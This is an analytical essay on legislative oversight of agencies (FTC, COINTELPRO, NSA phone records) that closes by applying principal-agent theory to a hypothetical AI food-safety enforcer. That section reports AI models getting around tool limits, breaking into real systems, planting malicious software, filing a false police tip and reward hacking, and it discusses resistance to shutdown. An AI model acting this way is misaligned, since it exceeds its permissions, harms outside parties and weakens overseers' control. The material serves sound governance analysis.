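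The dismissals probably explain only part of this, because the administration was also cutting staff across the government, and the two effects are hard to separate. The Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* found that the five offices with the steepest combined reductions had all lost their inspectors general at the start of the administration.

There are also signs that the remaining inspectors are less independent. Katz and Alms report that the new inspector general for Veterans Affairs had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary. An acting inspector general at the Education Department seems to have lost the post over a report that layoffs had hindered work required by Congress (Newhouse 2026, *Education Department layoffs hindered congressionally mandated activities, inspector general reports*). Inspectors who stay can also face obstruction. *Undoing Accountability*,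 a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, quotes one who complained that an agency's "intransigence" was impeding a criminal investigation.

A drop in inspectors' reports makes bad behaviour harder to detect, but it doesn't show that agencies are behaving worse. Most of the infractions Feinstein studied came from these reports, so if inspectors write fewer, similar data will show fewer infractions recurring, and agencies could appear to improve even if their behaviour hasn't changed.

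### Leaving the work to another committee

Adding more monitors can fail to make up for the weaknesses of a single one, even when they all want the same thing, as Gailmard (2009) showed in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*. In the model, two committees oversee an agency that runs a project. The agency knows whether the project is expensive because the work is difficult or because the agency is wasteful. Either committee can pay for an audit that might reveal the reason, and both committees learn the result.

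Suppose the kitchen inspectorate has two such committees, and learning the answer is worth 10 to each. An audit costs 2 and succeeds 70% of the time. If one committee has already decided to audit, a second audit raises the chance of an answer by 21 percentage points, to 91%, because it might succeed where the first fails. That increase is worth 2.1 to the second committee, slightly more than the audit costs, so it audits too.

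If better methods raise an audit's success rate to 75%, a second audit would add less than 19 percentage points to the chance of an answer. That is worth about 1.9 to the second committee, less than the audit costs, so it relies on the first committee's audit. The chance of an answer falls from 91% to 75%, and the committees' combined gain, after paying for the audits, falls from 14.2 to 13. The second audit would have been worth almost 3.8 to the two committees together, but each committee counts only its own benefit when deciding whether to pay. If an audit cost 8, neither committee would audit, even though one audit would be worth 15 to them jointly.

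Committees do not always free-ride on each other's audits. Both audit if doing so takes few enough resources, and members may also want publicity for exposing waste, since they don't have to share that publicity. Gailmard shows that a legislature can do too little oversight even when its members all agree, but not how often this happens.

Gailmard's model conflicts with one of Feinstein's recommendations. Feinstein wants several committees to oversee each agency, so that if one avoids a hearing for political reasons, another can hold it. In Gailmard's model, committees avoid oversight because it takes effort and another committee might do it instead, and adding committees strengthens that temptation. Feinstein's remedy should therefore work better for controversial subjects that a particular committee wants to protect than for dull ones that no committee wants. In Clinton's survey, agencies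 with more committees reported less congressional influence, which gives some support to Gailmard's concern, although the survey did not test free-riding directly.

### Working on what the overseer can see

Monitoring can also distort an agency's work, as in Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model of visible and hidden effort. An overseer's demands can improve a rule and still waste effort, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose a rule's quality is the square root of the days officials spend on the written record, which the overseer sees, plus the square root of the days they spend on analysis, which it doesn't.

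| | Days on the record | Days on analysis | Total days | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 49 | 49 | 98 | 14 |
| Overseer insists on a fuller record | 81 | 36 | 117 | 15 |
| Same total, divided evenly | 58.5 | 58.5 | 117 | 15.3 |

The overseer has reason to insist on the fuller record, because it gets a better rule. But the agency does less analysis than before, and the same amount of work could have produced an even better rule. If the overseer asks for even more, the agency may abandon a rule that both would have preferred to the existing policy.

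The overseer in this model has only a veto, so applying the model to congressional hearings is an inference. If it does apply, oversight may cause a harm that Ban and Hill could not measure. An agency under pressure to reduce improper payments can demand more documents from every applicant. Its improper payment rate would fall, but some eligible people would wait longer or give up, and the rate would not include them. Ban and Hill suggest that Congress might accept more mistakes in disaster relief to get the money out quickly.

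In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, reforms help when they make disclosure easier or the overseer more expert. Forcing agencies to disclose more doesn't help. The agency has no reason to hide its effort, since visible effort helps it win approval. Much of its work stays hidden because it is hard to show or because the overseer couldn't judge it. For a committee, this might mean hiring someone who understands payment systems before asking for another report about them.

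## How did oversight deal with enforcement agencies that outgrew their mandates?

The studies of hearings and audits mostly concern agencies that did their assigned work badly. An agency that outgrows its mandate may work hard, and its officials may sincerely believe the law allows what they are doing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was accused of outgrowing its mandate in the 1970s, when the industries it regulated could see it expanding. The FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) expanded in secret, and Congress took far longer to respond.

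### The FTC and children's television

The FTC enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and for decades Congress largely left it to decide what was unfair. Critics in the 1960s complained that the agency did too little. According to the FTC's collection of reports about itself, President Nixon asked the American Bar Association to study the agency after a report by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's team. Miles Kirkpatrick, who chaired the study, soon became FTC chairman. *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission* describes how the new leaders pursued an aggressive agenda, including a huge case against the oil industry and an investigation into whether to break up General Motors.

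In 1975 the Magnuson–Moss Act confirmed that the FTC could write consumer protection rules for whole industries, as well as suing companies one at a time, but it required a more trial-like procedure than ordinary notice and comment. By early 1980 the FTC had about twenty rules in progress or recently completed, on subjects such as funerals, hearing aids and vocational schools. Gellhorn, in *The Wages of Zealotry*, counted only three that had started after Michael Pertschuk became chairman in 1977.

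One of those three was a proposal in April 1978 to restrict television advertising to children. It would have banned all advertising in programmes that many very young children watched, because children that young could not understand what an advertisement was for. For older children, it would have banned advertisements for the foods that did most harm to teeth, and made advertisers of other sugary foods pay for health messages. Beales (2004), in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, notes that three advocacy groups had asked for such a rule and that the head of the Food and Drug Administration had also urged the FTC to act.

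Westen, who ran the proceeding, recalled in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006) that the ban was hard to write because young children mostly watched the same programmes as everyone else. A rule limited to programmes in which half the viewers were about six or seven would have covered only *Captain Kangaroo*. To cover Saturday-morning television, the FTC would have had to lower the threshold to about 19%, which would have banned advertising in programmes where over 80% of viewers were older children or adults.

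The affected industries raised $16 million, about a quarter of the FTC's annual budget, to fight the proposal. Cereal, sugar, sweet and toy companies joined broadcasters and wheat farmers, as did cigarette companies, which expected to be the next target. Westen later thought the FTC should have proposed one restriction at a time, because a single large proposal had united every possible opponent.

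In the autumn of 1979, a Senate committee held seven days of hearings at which one industry after another complained about the FTC. The committee then voted 15 to 0 to restrict the agency's powers, according to TIME's *Business*. Congress also let the FTC's funding lapse, which briefly shut the agency down in the spring of 1980.

President Carter signed the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act on 28 May 1980. It forbade the FTC to restrict children's advertising as unfair, added steps to rulemaking and gave Congress a legislative veto over FTC rules, which was unconstitutional under *Chadha*. The Act was milder than many earlier bills. *The FTC in the 1980's* (1981), by a lawyer at the National Association of Manufacturers, points out that the Act ended only one proceeding and let others continue within limits. In 1981 the FTC's staff concluded that advertising to young children was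 a legitimate concern but that they could find no workable rule, and the FTC closed the case.

### Had the FTC run away from Congress?

In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, Weingast and Moran (1983) argued that the FTC had been following Congress all along, or at least the Senate subcommittee that oversaw its consumer work. Many newspapers and members of Congress instead called the FTC a runaway agency that Congress had finally caught. Weingast and Moran had made the same argument to general readers a year earlier, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*.

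Their history starts with Warren Magnuson, Philip Hart and Frank Moss, senators who wanted a more active FTC and used the subcommittee for hearings on subjects that the FTC later took up. Most of the rules that members of Congress attacked in 1979 had originated in Congress or at its urging, and as late as 1977 members were complaining that the FTC moved too slowly. Pertschuk had been the Senate Commerce Committee's chief of staff and had written many of the laws the FTC enforced.

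The subcommittee then shrank from fourteen members in 1976 to six in 1977, only two of whom had served on it before. Average service fell from 5.6 years to 1.7. According to Weingast and Moran, the new members punished the FTC for policies that their predecessors had wanted.

To test this, Weingast and Moran used ratings from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal group that scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their votes. The ratings alone predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC matters. They then compared the subcommittee's ratings with the FTC's mix of cases from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, which makes lenders disclose their terms. It brought a smaller share under older laws on fur, wool and textile labels, and under the Robinson–Patman Act, which protects small businesses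 from suppliers that charge larger rivals less.

Their figures for the late 1970s show a sharp move away from consumer activism:

| Average ADA rating | 1977 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Full Senate | 46 | 38 |
| Consumer subcommittee | 57 | 26 |
| Subcommittee chairman | 50 | 32 |

But these figures don't fit the story of a sudden turnover well. In 1977, when most of the members were already new, the subcommittee was still more liberal than the full Senate. It became more conservative than the Senate only over the next two years. Some of that shift may reflect further changes in membership, but Wendell Ford was chairman in both years, and his own ADA rating fell by 18 points. Either his views had changed or the ADA had scored different votes.

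The data on cases stop in 1976, so they can't show how the FTC responded to the new subcommittee. Weingast and Moran only predict from the earlier pattern that lending cases would fall drastically. That pattern may be partly a coincidence. Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act in 1968, so the FTC could bring no cases under it in the first years of the data, whatever the subcommittee wanted. Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, a weak source because it consists of unsigned student notes, says that the statistics had serious problems and that the two researchers redid the work with Randall Calvert in 1986.

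### Moe's objections

In a 1987 article, Terry Moe disputed both the history and the inference drawn from it. He gave much more of the credit for the FTC's revival to presidents and their appointees. The order of events supports this, since Nixon requested the study that prompted reform and then chose the people who led the agency, though the subcommittee may have encouraged them.

Moe also argued that evidence of congressional influence does not prove congressional dominance. If the president, the subcommittee and the FTC's own staff all became more supportive of consumer protection in the same years, anyone who measures only the subcommittee's views will attribute the whole change to the subcommittee. Moe thought that the theory treated an agency as little more than an extension of Congress and never explained how a committee could control one so closely with rather clumsy tools.

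Others had already raised more specific doubts in letters to Regulation, the magazine that published the 1982 article. Paul Chassy, a legal scholar, attributed the drop in Robinson–Patman cases to the departure of an earlier FTC chairman, Paul Rand Dixon. He argued that consumer cases fell because the FTC was turning to industry-wide rules, and that Congress, if anything, wanted more cases. He added that Ford had a low ADA rating but a good record on consumer protection. Robert Katzmann, who had written a book on the FTC, objected that the test ignored the House, almost all of the Senate, and the professional habits of the FTC's lawyers and economists.

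Weingast and Moran replied that such habits constrain an agency without guiding it, just as union rules constrain the design of a factory whose purpose is still profit. In their view, FTC officials could invent whatever policies they liked, but only those that pleased the subcommittee's constituents would survive. This is a reasonable theory of which policies last but a much weaker account of what an agency does in the meantime, and an enforcement agency can do a lot of damage in two or three years. In *The congressional-bureaucratic system*, a related article about the Securities and Exchange Commission, Weingast called congressional supremacy an extreme view and used it mainly to show that the opposite extreme was wrong.

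Pertschuk's own account suggests that the FTC failed to anticipate how Congress would react. In his 1981 lecture *Stoning the National Nanny*, the former chairman admitted that he had expected the children's advertising proposal to be fairly safe, because few politicians would want to defend "junk food" advertisers against families. Despite 14 years on the Senate committee's staff, he had not fully grasped that its liberal majority was gone. The FTC's new leaders had also neglected to visit the members who controlled its budget. If a chairman with this much experience of Congress misjudged it so badly, other officials probably often fail to anticipate its wishes too.

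Some of the argument survives Moe's objections. Congress had asked for much of what the FTC did, so the agency had not spent a decade defying it. The shortage of hostile hearings before 1979 doesn't show that members had lost control, since many of them liked the FTC's work. And Congress could clearly stop a policy when enough members wanted to. But the evidence doesn't show that one subcommittee steered the agency, or that turnover on the subcommittee caused the confrontation. Pertschuk thought that by late 1979 almost any bill labelled regulatory reform would have passed the House by two to one and the Senate by three to two. Against majorities like those, the old subcommittee might have delayed the attack but probably couldn't have prevented it.

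### Did the alarm protect the mandate or the firms?

McCubbins and colleagues theorize that the people a law is meant to benefit raise the alarm when an agency fails to carry it out. In the FTC's case, the businesses the law was meant to restrain raised the alarm. Pertschuk quotes Senator John Danforth's remark that he heard complaints about the FTC at every Kiwanis or Rotary lunch in Missouri. Those lunches attract business owners but few people who have bought a bad hearing aid.

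The children's proposal also drew criticism from outside industry. *The Washington Post* called it "a preposterous intervention" that would make the FTC a "great national nanny". Beales describes the newspaper as normally a reliable friend of an activist FTC. Under Lupia and McCubbins's model, its complaint was more credible than an advertiser's because the newspaper seemed to share the FTC's general aims. The staff's failure to find a workable rule also supports the critics, although Westen says the proceeding ended mainly for political reasons.

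It is harder to say whether the proposal exceeded the FTC's mandate. Gellhorn doubted that Congress had meant the word "unfair" to cover truthful advertisements for products that are not inherently harmful, especially when parents do the buying. Magnuson and Moss might have disagreed. No court settled the question, and the 1980 law did not really settle it either, because in it a later Congress set a new limit rather than interpreting the old one. I don't think the phrase "jurisdiction creep" is useful when a statute is this vague. The FTC was testing how far its mandate reached, and most of Congress disliked how far the agency took it.

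The other complaints are easier to judge because they concerned ordinary consumer protection and antitrust work. Industries asked Congress to stop an FTC rule that would have made funeral directors list their prices, and an order that made encyclopaedia sellers identify themselves at the door. They also wanted protection from an antitrust case against Sunkist, the fruit cooperative, and from efforts to remove restrictions on competition among professionals. Pertschuk, who was not a neutral source, says that no industry witness in the seven days of hearings criticised a rule the FTC had actually put into force.

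Some members took the industries' side for reasons unrelated to the mandate. One old ally told Pertschuk that his campaign treasurer of ten years was a leading funeral director, so the most he could do for the FTC was stay silent and vote late. Others changed their minds when they heard from someone outside the industries. Joseph Early, a Massachusetts congressman, attacked the FTC at a budget hearing in March 1979 and asked what it had ever done for the citizens of Worcester. A lobbyist for the sugar, cereal and broadcasting companies had already visited him. Pertschuk's staff found fifteen advertisements in three days of the Worcester newspaper that reflected FTC actions, such as ads for discounts on jeans, which the manufacturer had once prevented. A year later Early praised the agency.

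Others eventually defended the FTC. Older people wrote to their representatives after the House voted to kill the funeral rule, and trade unions and consumer groups lobbied alongside them. Their pressure may help explain why the final law was milder than the bills. In *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 2313*, Carter (1980) warned that justice would suffer if powerful interests could turn to politics as an alternative to the legal process.

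The alarm therefore stopped one doubtful proposal and gave many firms a chance to escape enforcement that was well within the FTC's mandate. It also did lasting harm. Congress did not formally reauthorise the agency for more than a decade, and the FTC largely stopped starting new rules under the 1975 Act. Lubbers (2016), in *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*, blames the extra procedures for slowing the agency down. Other legal scholars think that the FTC's later leaders didn't want to make rules.

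### COINTELPRO

Advertisers could read the FTC's proposal before it affected them, but the targets of COINTELPRO, a secret FBI programme, usually did not know that the government was behind their troubles. The FBI began the programme in 1956 to disrupt the American Communist Party, then extended it to other socialists, the Ku Klux Klan, black political organisations and opponents of the Vietnam War. The FBI had authority to investigate crime and espionage, but it had started punishing people for their politics. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people dismissed from their jobs and spread false rumours that loyal members of a group were informers.

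Someone who lost a job because of an anonymous letter from the FBI could complain about the employer but not about the FBI, whose role was hidden. Regular inspection by Congress might have made up for the lack of complaints, but Congress did little of it. The FBI described parts of the programme to a few members of a House appropriations subcommittee in closed sessions, and they did not stop it. Oversight of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was no better organised. *Police Patrols vs. Fire Alarms* (2004), which draws on the papers of dead legislators, found that Congress watched the CIA much more vigorously in 1958 than in 1950 or 1955, but never systematically.

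COINTELPRO came to light after activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and posted its files to journalists and two members of Congress. Both members gave the files to the FBI, but *The Washington Post* published a story about them. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, ended the programme the next month. One of the stolen documents contained the unexplained word "COINTELPRO", and a television reporter, Carl Stern, had to sue the government to find out what it meant. He received the first documents in December 1973.

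The Senate did not open a full investigation until January 1975, after newspaper reports that the CIA had spied on Americans. The Church Committee, named after its chairman, Senator Frank Church, could demand documents and had a large staff to read them. It found that the FBI had approved more than 2,300 COINTELPRO actions. It also revealed that the NSA had been getting copies of Americans' international telegrams from the telegraph companies since 1945.

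This was police-patrol oversight on an unusual scale, though a fire alarm had prompted it. Congress then tried to make the patrols permanent. The Senate created a standing intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977. A 1978 law set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges meet in secret to approve surveillance for intelligence purposes inside the United States.

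### The NSA's phone records

Those permanent overseers all knew about the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records long before the public did. The collection began in October 2001 on President Bush's authority. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. In 2006 the surveillance court approved the collection under a law that let the government obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that nearly everyone's records were relevant because analysts needed all of them to find the few that mattered.

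The court allowed analysts to search the records only for numbers they had good reason to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule from the start. An automatic system compared each day's new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard. The NSA had wrongly assured the court that all of them did. Judge Reggie Walton made the government seek approval for individual searches until the NSA had reviewed its systems, which took about six months.

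The court had therefore missed the violation for more than two years and learned of it from the government itself. It then imposed a real penalty. But its compliance reports covered the rules for searching the records, not whether the law allowed the NSA to collect them. The court heard only the government's lawyers on that question and did not explain its reasoning in a full opinion until 2013.

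The intelligence committees knew of the collection and mostly supported it, and Congress renewed the law in 2010 and 2011. Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who sat on the Senate committee, objected, but secrecy rules prevented them from telling voters why. They could only warn that Americans would be shocked to learn how the government was interpreting the law. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered, "No, sir."

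Outsiders could not do much either. *USA Today* reported on the collection in 2006, but the government did not confirm it. In a February 2013 case about a different NSA programme, the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not sue because they couldn't show that the government had intercepted their communications. Four months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a secret court order for the records of Verizon's customers. The American Civil Liberties Union could now sue because it was a Verizon customer.

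An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law had never authorised the collection of phone records. The following month, Congress passed a statute ending it from November. By then the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a government body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, had found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

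### Why legislators don't look harder

The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that weak intelligence oversight follows from the same electoral motives that McCubbins and Schwartz used to explain fire-alarm oversight. Few voters or organised groups reward members for understanding the NSA. Members can't take credit for secret work, and gaining expertise in the agencies takes years. The House has also limited how long most members can serve on its intelligence committee, so many leave soon after learning how the agencies work. Other committees keep much of the power over the agencies' budgets, and Congress has repeatedly declined to change this.

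Zegart explains why legislators might neglect the subject, but the phone records case also involved members who knew the facts and approved. Better incentives to investigate would not have changed their view. They might have had to defend it in public, though, if the programme's legal basis had not been secret.

Closer inspection can still work. The surveillance court found that FBI staff had repeatedly misused another collection of communications, which the NSA gathers by targeting foreigners abroad. They had searched it for information about protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. After the FBI tightened its rules, its reported searches for Americans' information fell from almost 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023 and 5,500 in 2024. Changes in how the FBI ran and counted searches explain some of the first drop, but the overall fall is still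 substantial.

Several of these checks have since weakened. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it with one member and unable to open new investigations as a board. That May the FBI closed the separate office that had audited its searches. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* makes it less likely that Congress can protect members of such a board from dismissal. The surveillance court and the intelligence committees remain, but both depend heavily on what the agencies tell them.

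### Comparing the cases

| | Children's advertising | COINTELPRO | Phone records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could those affected see it? | Yes, before it took effect | Rarely | No |
| Organised opponents with proof | Whole industries | None before 1971 | None before 2013 |
| How it came to light | The FTC announced it | Burglary | Leak |
| Time until clear public proof | None | Almost 15 years | Almost 12 years |
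| Time from then until it ended | About two years, before any rule took effect | About a month | About two and a half years |

Visibility seems to explain most of the difference in speed. Organisation also mattered, because supporters of the FTC's funeral rule could see what was happening too but acted more slowly than the funeral directors. COINTELPRO's quick end shows how much the FBI had relied on secrecy, although Congress took several more years to create lasting controls.

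Consumers lost some protection because Congress restricted the whole FTC in response to a proposal that had not yet affected anyone. In the secret cases, the targets had already been harmed, and the people who exposed the harm took serious risks. The burglars could have gone to prison, and Snowden fled to Russia. Snowden also took many foreign intelligence documents that had nothing to do with Americans' phone records. An internal channel for testing the programme's legality might have prevented that damage, but the officials and judges who ran the existing channels had already accepted the government's interpretation of the law.

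## Which assumptions of these theories hold for an AI enforcer?

Political scientists built their theories of oversight around people with careers, budgets and beliefs, like the officials who ran COINTELPRO and the NSA's phone records programme. An AI enforcer is an AI system with authority to detect and act on violations of a set of rules. McCubbins and the other theorists of congressional control did not write about such systems, so applying their work to one is an inference. A few scholars have begun to examine how well that inference holds, and several incidents in 2026 provide some evidence.

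### An AI kitchen inspector

Suppose the legislature lets the kitchen inspectorate replace most of its inspectors with an AI system. Cameras and thermometers in 20,000 restaurant kitchens send it data. It decides whether each kitchen is breaking the food safety rules every ten minutes of a twelve-hour day, or 1.44 million times a day in total. It may issue a warning, fine a restaurant up to $500 or close a kitchen for 24 hours on its own, but only a human official may revoke a licence. The statute sets the goal of reducing food poisoning, the inspectorate has turned that goal into written instructions, and a private company trained the model that applies them.

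The inspectorate has kept fifty officials, who each review 100 decisions a day. Together they check about one decision in 290. If the system is wrong once in a thousand decisions, it makes 1,440 mistakes a day, and the officials will see about five of them if they choose cases at random.

The AI inspector can, by design, act without consent, which is one of McCubbins's three conditions for trouble. The other two are harder to judge, namely whether its interests conflict with the legislature's and whether anyone can check it effectively afterwards.

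### What stands in for interests?

A human inspector may want a promotion, an easier day or a later job with a restaurant chain, and a legislature can use these wishes to influence the inspector. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that this method doesn't transfer easily to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, because they don't necessarily value money or freedom. Developers might be able to build in a concern for the agent's own resources, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to solve. Kolt also thinks that harm from AI agents often comes from incompetence rather than disloyalty, especially in situations unlike their training data.

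Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, are more willing to apply the standard theory. They argue that all six assumptions of principal–agent models they examine are relevant to AI in government, although some apply only loosely. They accept that AI systems have no intentions, but point out that biased training data, mistakes in specifying the model or badly defined objectives can still make a system's output depart from a government's goals.

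On this view, whatever behaviour the training produced takes the place of interests. If the company trained the AI inspector on old decisions by human inspectors who went easy on the chains, the AI would probably do the same, even with no hope of a job at a chain. This is still drift, but a legislator looking for a corrupt motive would not find one.

An AI enforcer could also show something like slack. Developers call it "reward hacking" when a model gets high scores in training without doing the intended task, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says this becomes harder to reduce as models advance. A system that earned high scores for complete inspection records might learn to produce them whether or not it had examined the kitchen, like the inspectors who filled in the form without opening a refrigerator.

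The incidents of 2026 suggest another kind of failure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its web tool. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

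Persistence is almost the opposite of slack, and in an enforcer it could lead to jurisdiction creep. Suppose the AI inspector has to find out whether a cook washed his hands but isn't allowed to use the camera in the staff washroom. A persistent system might look for another way to get the footage.

Researchers have also produced behaviour that looks more like a real conflict of aims. Anthropic has published simulated cases in which a model acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or steer a human colleague. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude kept raising a safety problem after a fictional version of the company's chief executive told it to stop. Researchers constructed these scenarios, so the results show that such conflicts are possible but not how often they would arise in ordinary use.

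The assumption of conflicting aims therefore seems to hold well enough to justify oversight. But legislators can often guess an official's bias from the official's career or friends, and they have no equally simple way to guess a model's.

### What stands in for punishment?

Deterrence also depends on what the agent values. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that bureaucratic accountability requires people who respond to penalties. Officials respond because they value their time, rank and economic security. An AI system doesn't obviously value any of these, so an overseer can't count on the threat of penalties to improve its behavior.

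An overseer can still retrain the system, narrow its permissions or shut it down. Retraining changes how the system tends to act, rather than giving it a reason to act differently, as punishment would. The closest parallel in the evidence on agencies is Spence's finding that structural changes worked best when they were meant to alter the dam-licensing agency's preferences. If the parallel holds, retraining could be more powerful than punishment.

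Correcting an AI's behaviour is also imprecise. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic recreated part of the worst incident in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while two newer models did so in about 30%. The company suspects that changes in training explain the improvement, but it couldn't find a single cause for the original behaviour. It also warns that simulation results may not carry over to the real world. A legislature that ordered a company to correct an AI enforcer might get a large reduction in the harmful behaviour without eliminating it.

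Narrower permissions don't depend on the system's motives. The inspectorate could stop the AI inspector from closing kitchens and let it issue only warnings and fines. But this works only if the system can't get around the limit, and in 2026 Claude got around some technical barriers as well as instructions.

Shutdown is the most drastic remedy, and Kolt warns that it may be very costly where a lot depends on the system, or difficult if the system resists. Wuttke and colleagues describe a related problem called dependency. As a government replaces its experts with AI, it loses the ability to do the work itself, so delegation becomes harder to reverse. If the inspectorate shut down its AI system, its fifty officials, at perhaps four visits a day each, would need 100 working days to visit every kitchen once. The system's supplier would know this, so a threat to cancel its contract would not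 be very convincing.

Ordinary incentives still affect the people behind the AI system. A legislature can fine the company, cut the inspectorate's budget or call its head to a hearing. Kolt cites an argument by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that AI developers may care a lot about their reputations and could train their systems accordingly. The theories may therefore apply better to the company and the inspectorate than to the AI system.

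### Who is the principal?

Principal–agent models usually assume that the principal sets the terms and the agent accepts or rejects them. Wuttke and colleagues think this assumption is weak for AI in government, because officials often depend on outside suppliers and standard products. Kolt asks whose interests an AI agent should serve, since the company that built it may expect it to serve the company's commercial interests.

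The AI inspector's behaviour depends on the legislature's statute, the inspectorate's instructions and the company's training. If the company released an updated model that treated borderline cases more harshly, strictness could rise from 45 to 50 on the earlier scale. This would be drift in the usual sense, even though neither the legislature nor the inspectorate had decided on the change.

Dividing the work between organisations can also lead to mistakes. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a supposedly isolated test connected to the internet. But Schmitz and Bryson argue that AI need not make responsibility disappear. They think that when nobody can be held responsible, it is because of how people designed the technology and the institution, and that governments can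 design both so that a particular person answers for each result.

### How long before anyone knows?

Procedures can't give politicians time to intervene if an AI enforcer completes an action before anyone knows it has begun. For example, a restaurant might serve out a 24-hour closure before an official opened its file, when it would be too late for overseers to prevent the closure.

The incidents of 2026, none of which involved an AI enforcer, give some idea of how large this gap can be. In four of them, Claude models were attempting exercises that required breaking into a fictional target and retrieving secret information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and they attacked real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public library of Python programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password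 or key leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

The false police tip came from a more ordinary test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder.

| Incident | How long the model worked | Who found it, and how |
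|---|---|---|
| Three intrusions disclosed on 30 July 2026 | About 10 to 34 hours in each run | Anthropic, by searching about 141,000 records of tests |
| Intrusion in January 2026 | Also about 10 to 34 hours | Anthropic, in August, while collecting records for an outside investigator |
| False police tip on 18 July 2026 | Time to fill in one form | Anthropic, which told the police on 7 October |

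According to Fortune, the police did not know about the tip until the company told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The filter had prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also meant that no detective saw the tip and complained. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date of the company's notice, which puts the delay at 81 days. The AI inspector would make about 117 million decisions in that time, and a fault that affected one in 10,000 would cause more than 11,000 mistakes. Restaurant owners would report wrongful closures well before 81 days had passed, but hardly anyone would report a dirty kitchen that the system had passed as clean.

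The developer discovered all the incidents in the table, so in the terms of Lupia and McCubbins's model, the public relied on the agent's side to report on itself. The surveillance court also learned of the NSA's violations from the government. But outsiders are not always so dependent on the developer. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

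Even Anthropic's own first search missed the January intrusion. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, used an initial scan to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The wider search found no other cases as serious. No human staff could have read that many records, but the result depends partly on how well Claude recognises misconduct by other copies and versions of itself. Kolt warns that AI systems used as monitors can have the same faults as the systems they watch.

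Most government offices don't search for problems continuously. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six German federal, state and municipal agencies about how they supervised digital projects. Separate units for matters such as data protection and security had considerable power, including vetoes, but became involved only at specific events, such as the start of a project or the use of a new kind of data. Supervision generally stopped after approval.

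Some officials said that they reduced a project's scope before the digital units saw it. Theories of political control rely on this kind of anticipation, and it shows that deterrence can work on the people who build a system. But it works before approval, and any harm from an AI enforcer comes afterwards. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that AI agents need continuous oversight, and that much of it must come from the departments that use them, because the agents would produce too many events to refer each one to a separate unit. The officials also said that staff outside the digital units were already overworked and had few of the necessary skills.

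The study covers only six officials, all of whom had taken a course on AI coordinated by one of the researchers. They mostly described older kinds of digital project, so the researchers inferred the conclusion about AI agents. The inference is reasonable, because a system that makes 1.44 million decisions a day can go wrong on any day, not just when somebody adds a new feature.

Speed also weakens procedures that work by making some policies harder to defend. A duty to write a long justification won't discourage an agency much if its software can write one in a minute. In the earlier example, demanding procedures brought the inspectorate's choice down from 60 to 48. If AI cut the work of defending each policy by 99%, the same formula would give 59.4. The real change would probably be smaller, because the inspectorate could still lose in court.

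### One mistake, many copies

Theories of oversight usually treat an agency as a single agent, but a human agency contains many people who make different mistakes. Suppose 200 human inspectors each look after 100 kitchens, and each has a 5% chance of misreading a new rule on allergens. On average, ten will misread it and treat 1,000 kitchens wrongly. If one AI inspects all 20,000 kitchens with the same 5% chance of misreading the rule, it will usually treat every kitchen correctly, but one time in twenty it will treat them all wrongly. The average number of errors is the same, but the AI is far more likely to get every kitchen wrong at once.

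Outsiders may also find it harder to recognise an error that an AI enforcer repeats in every case. A business owner whose human inspector has misread a rule can point to a competitor who was treated differently, but that comparison is not available if the AI misreads the rule the same way for everyone.

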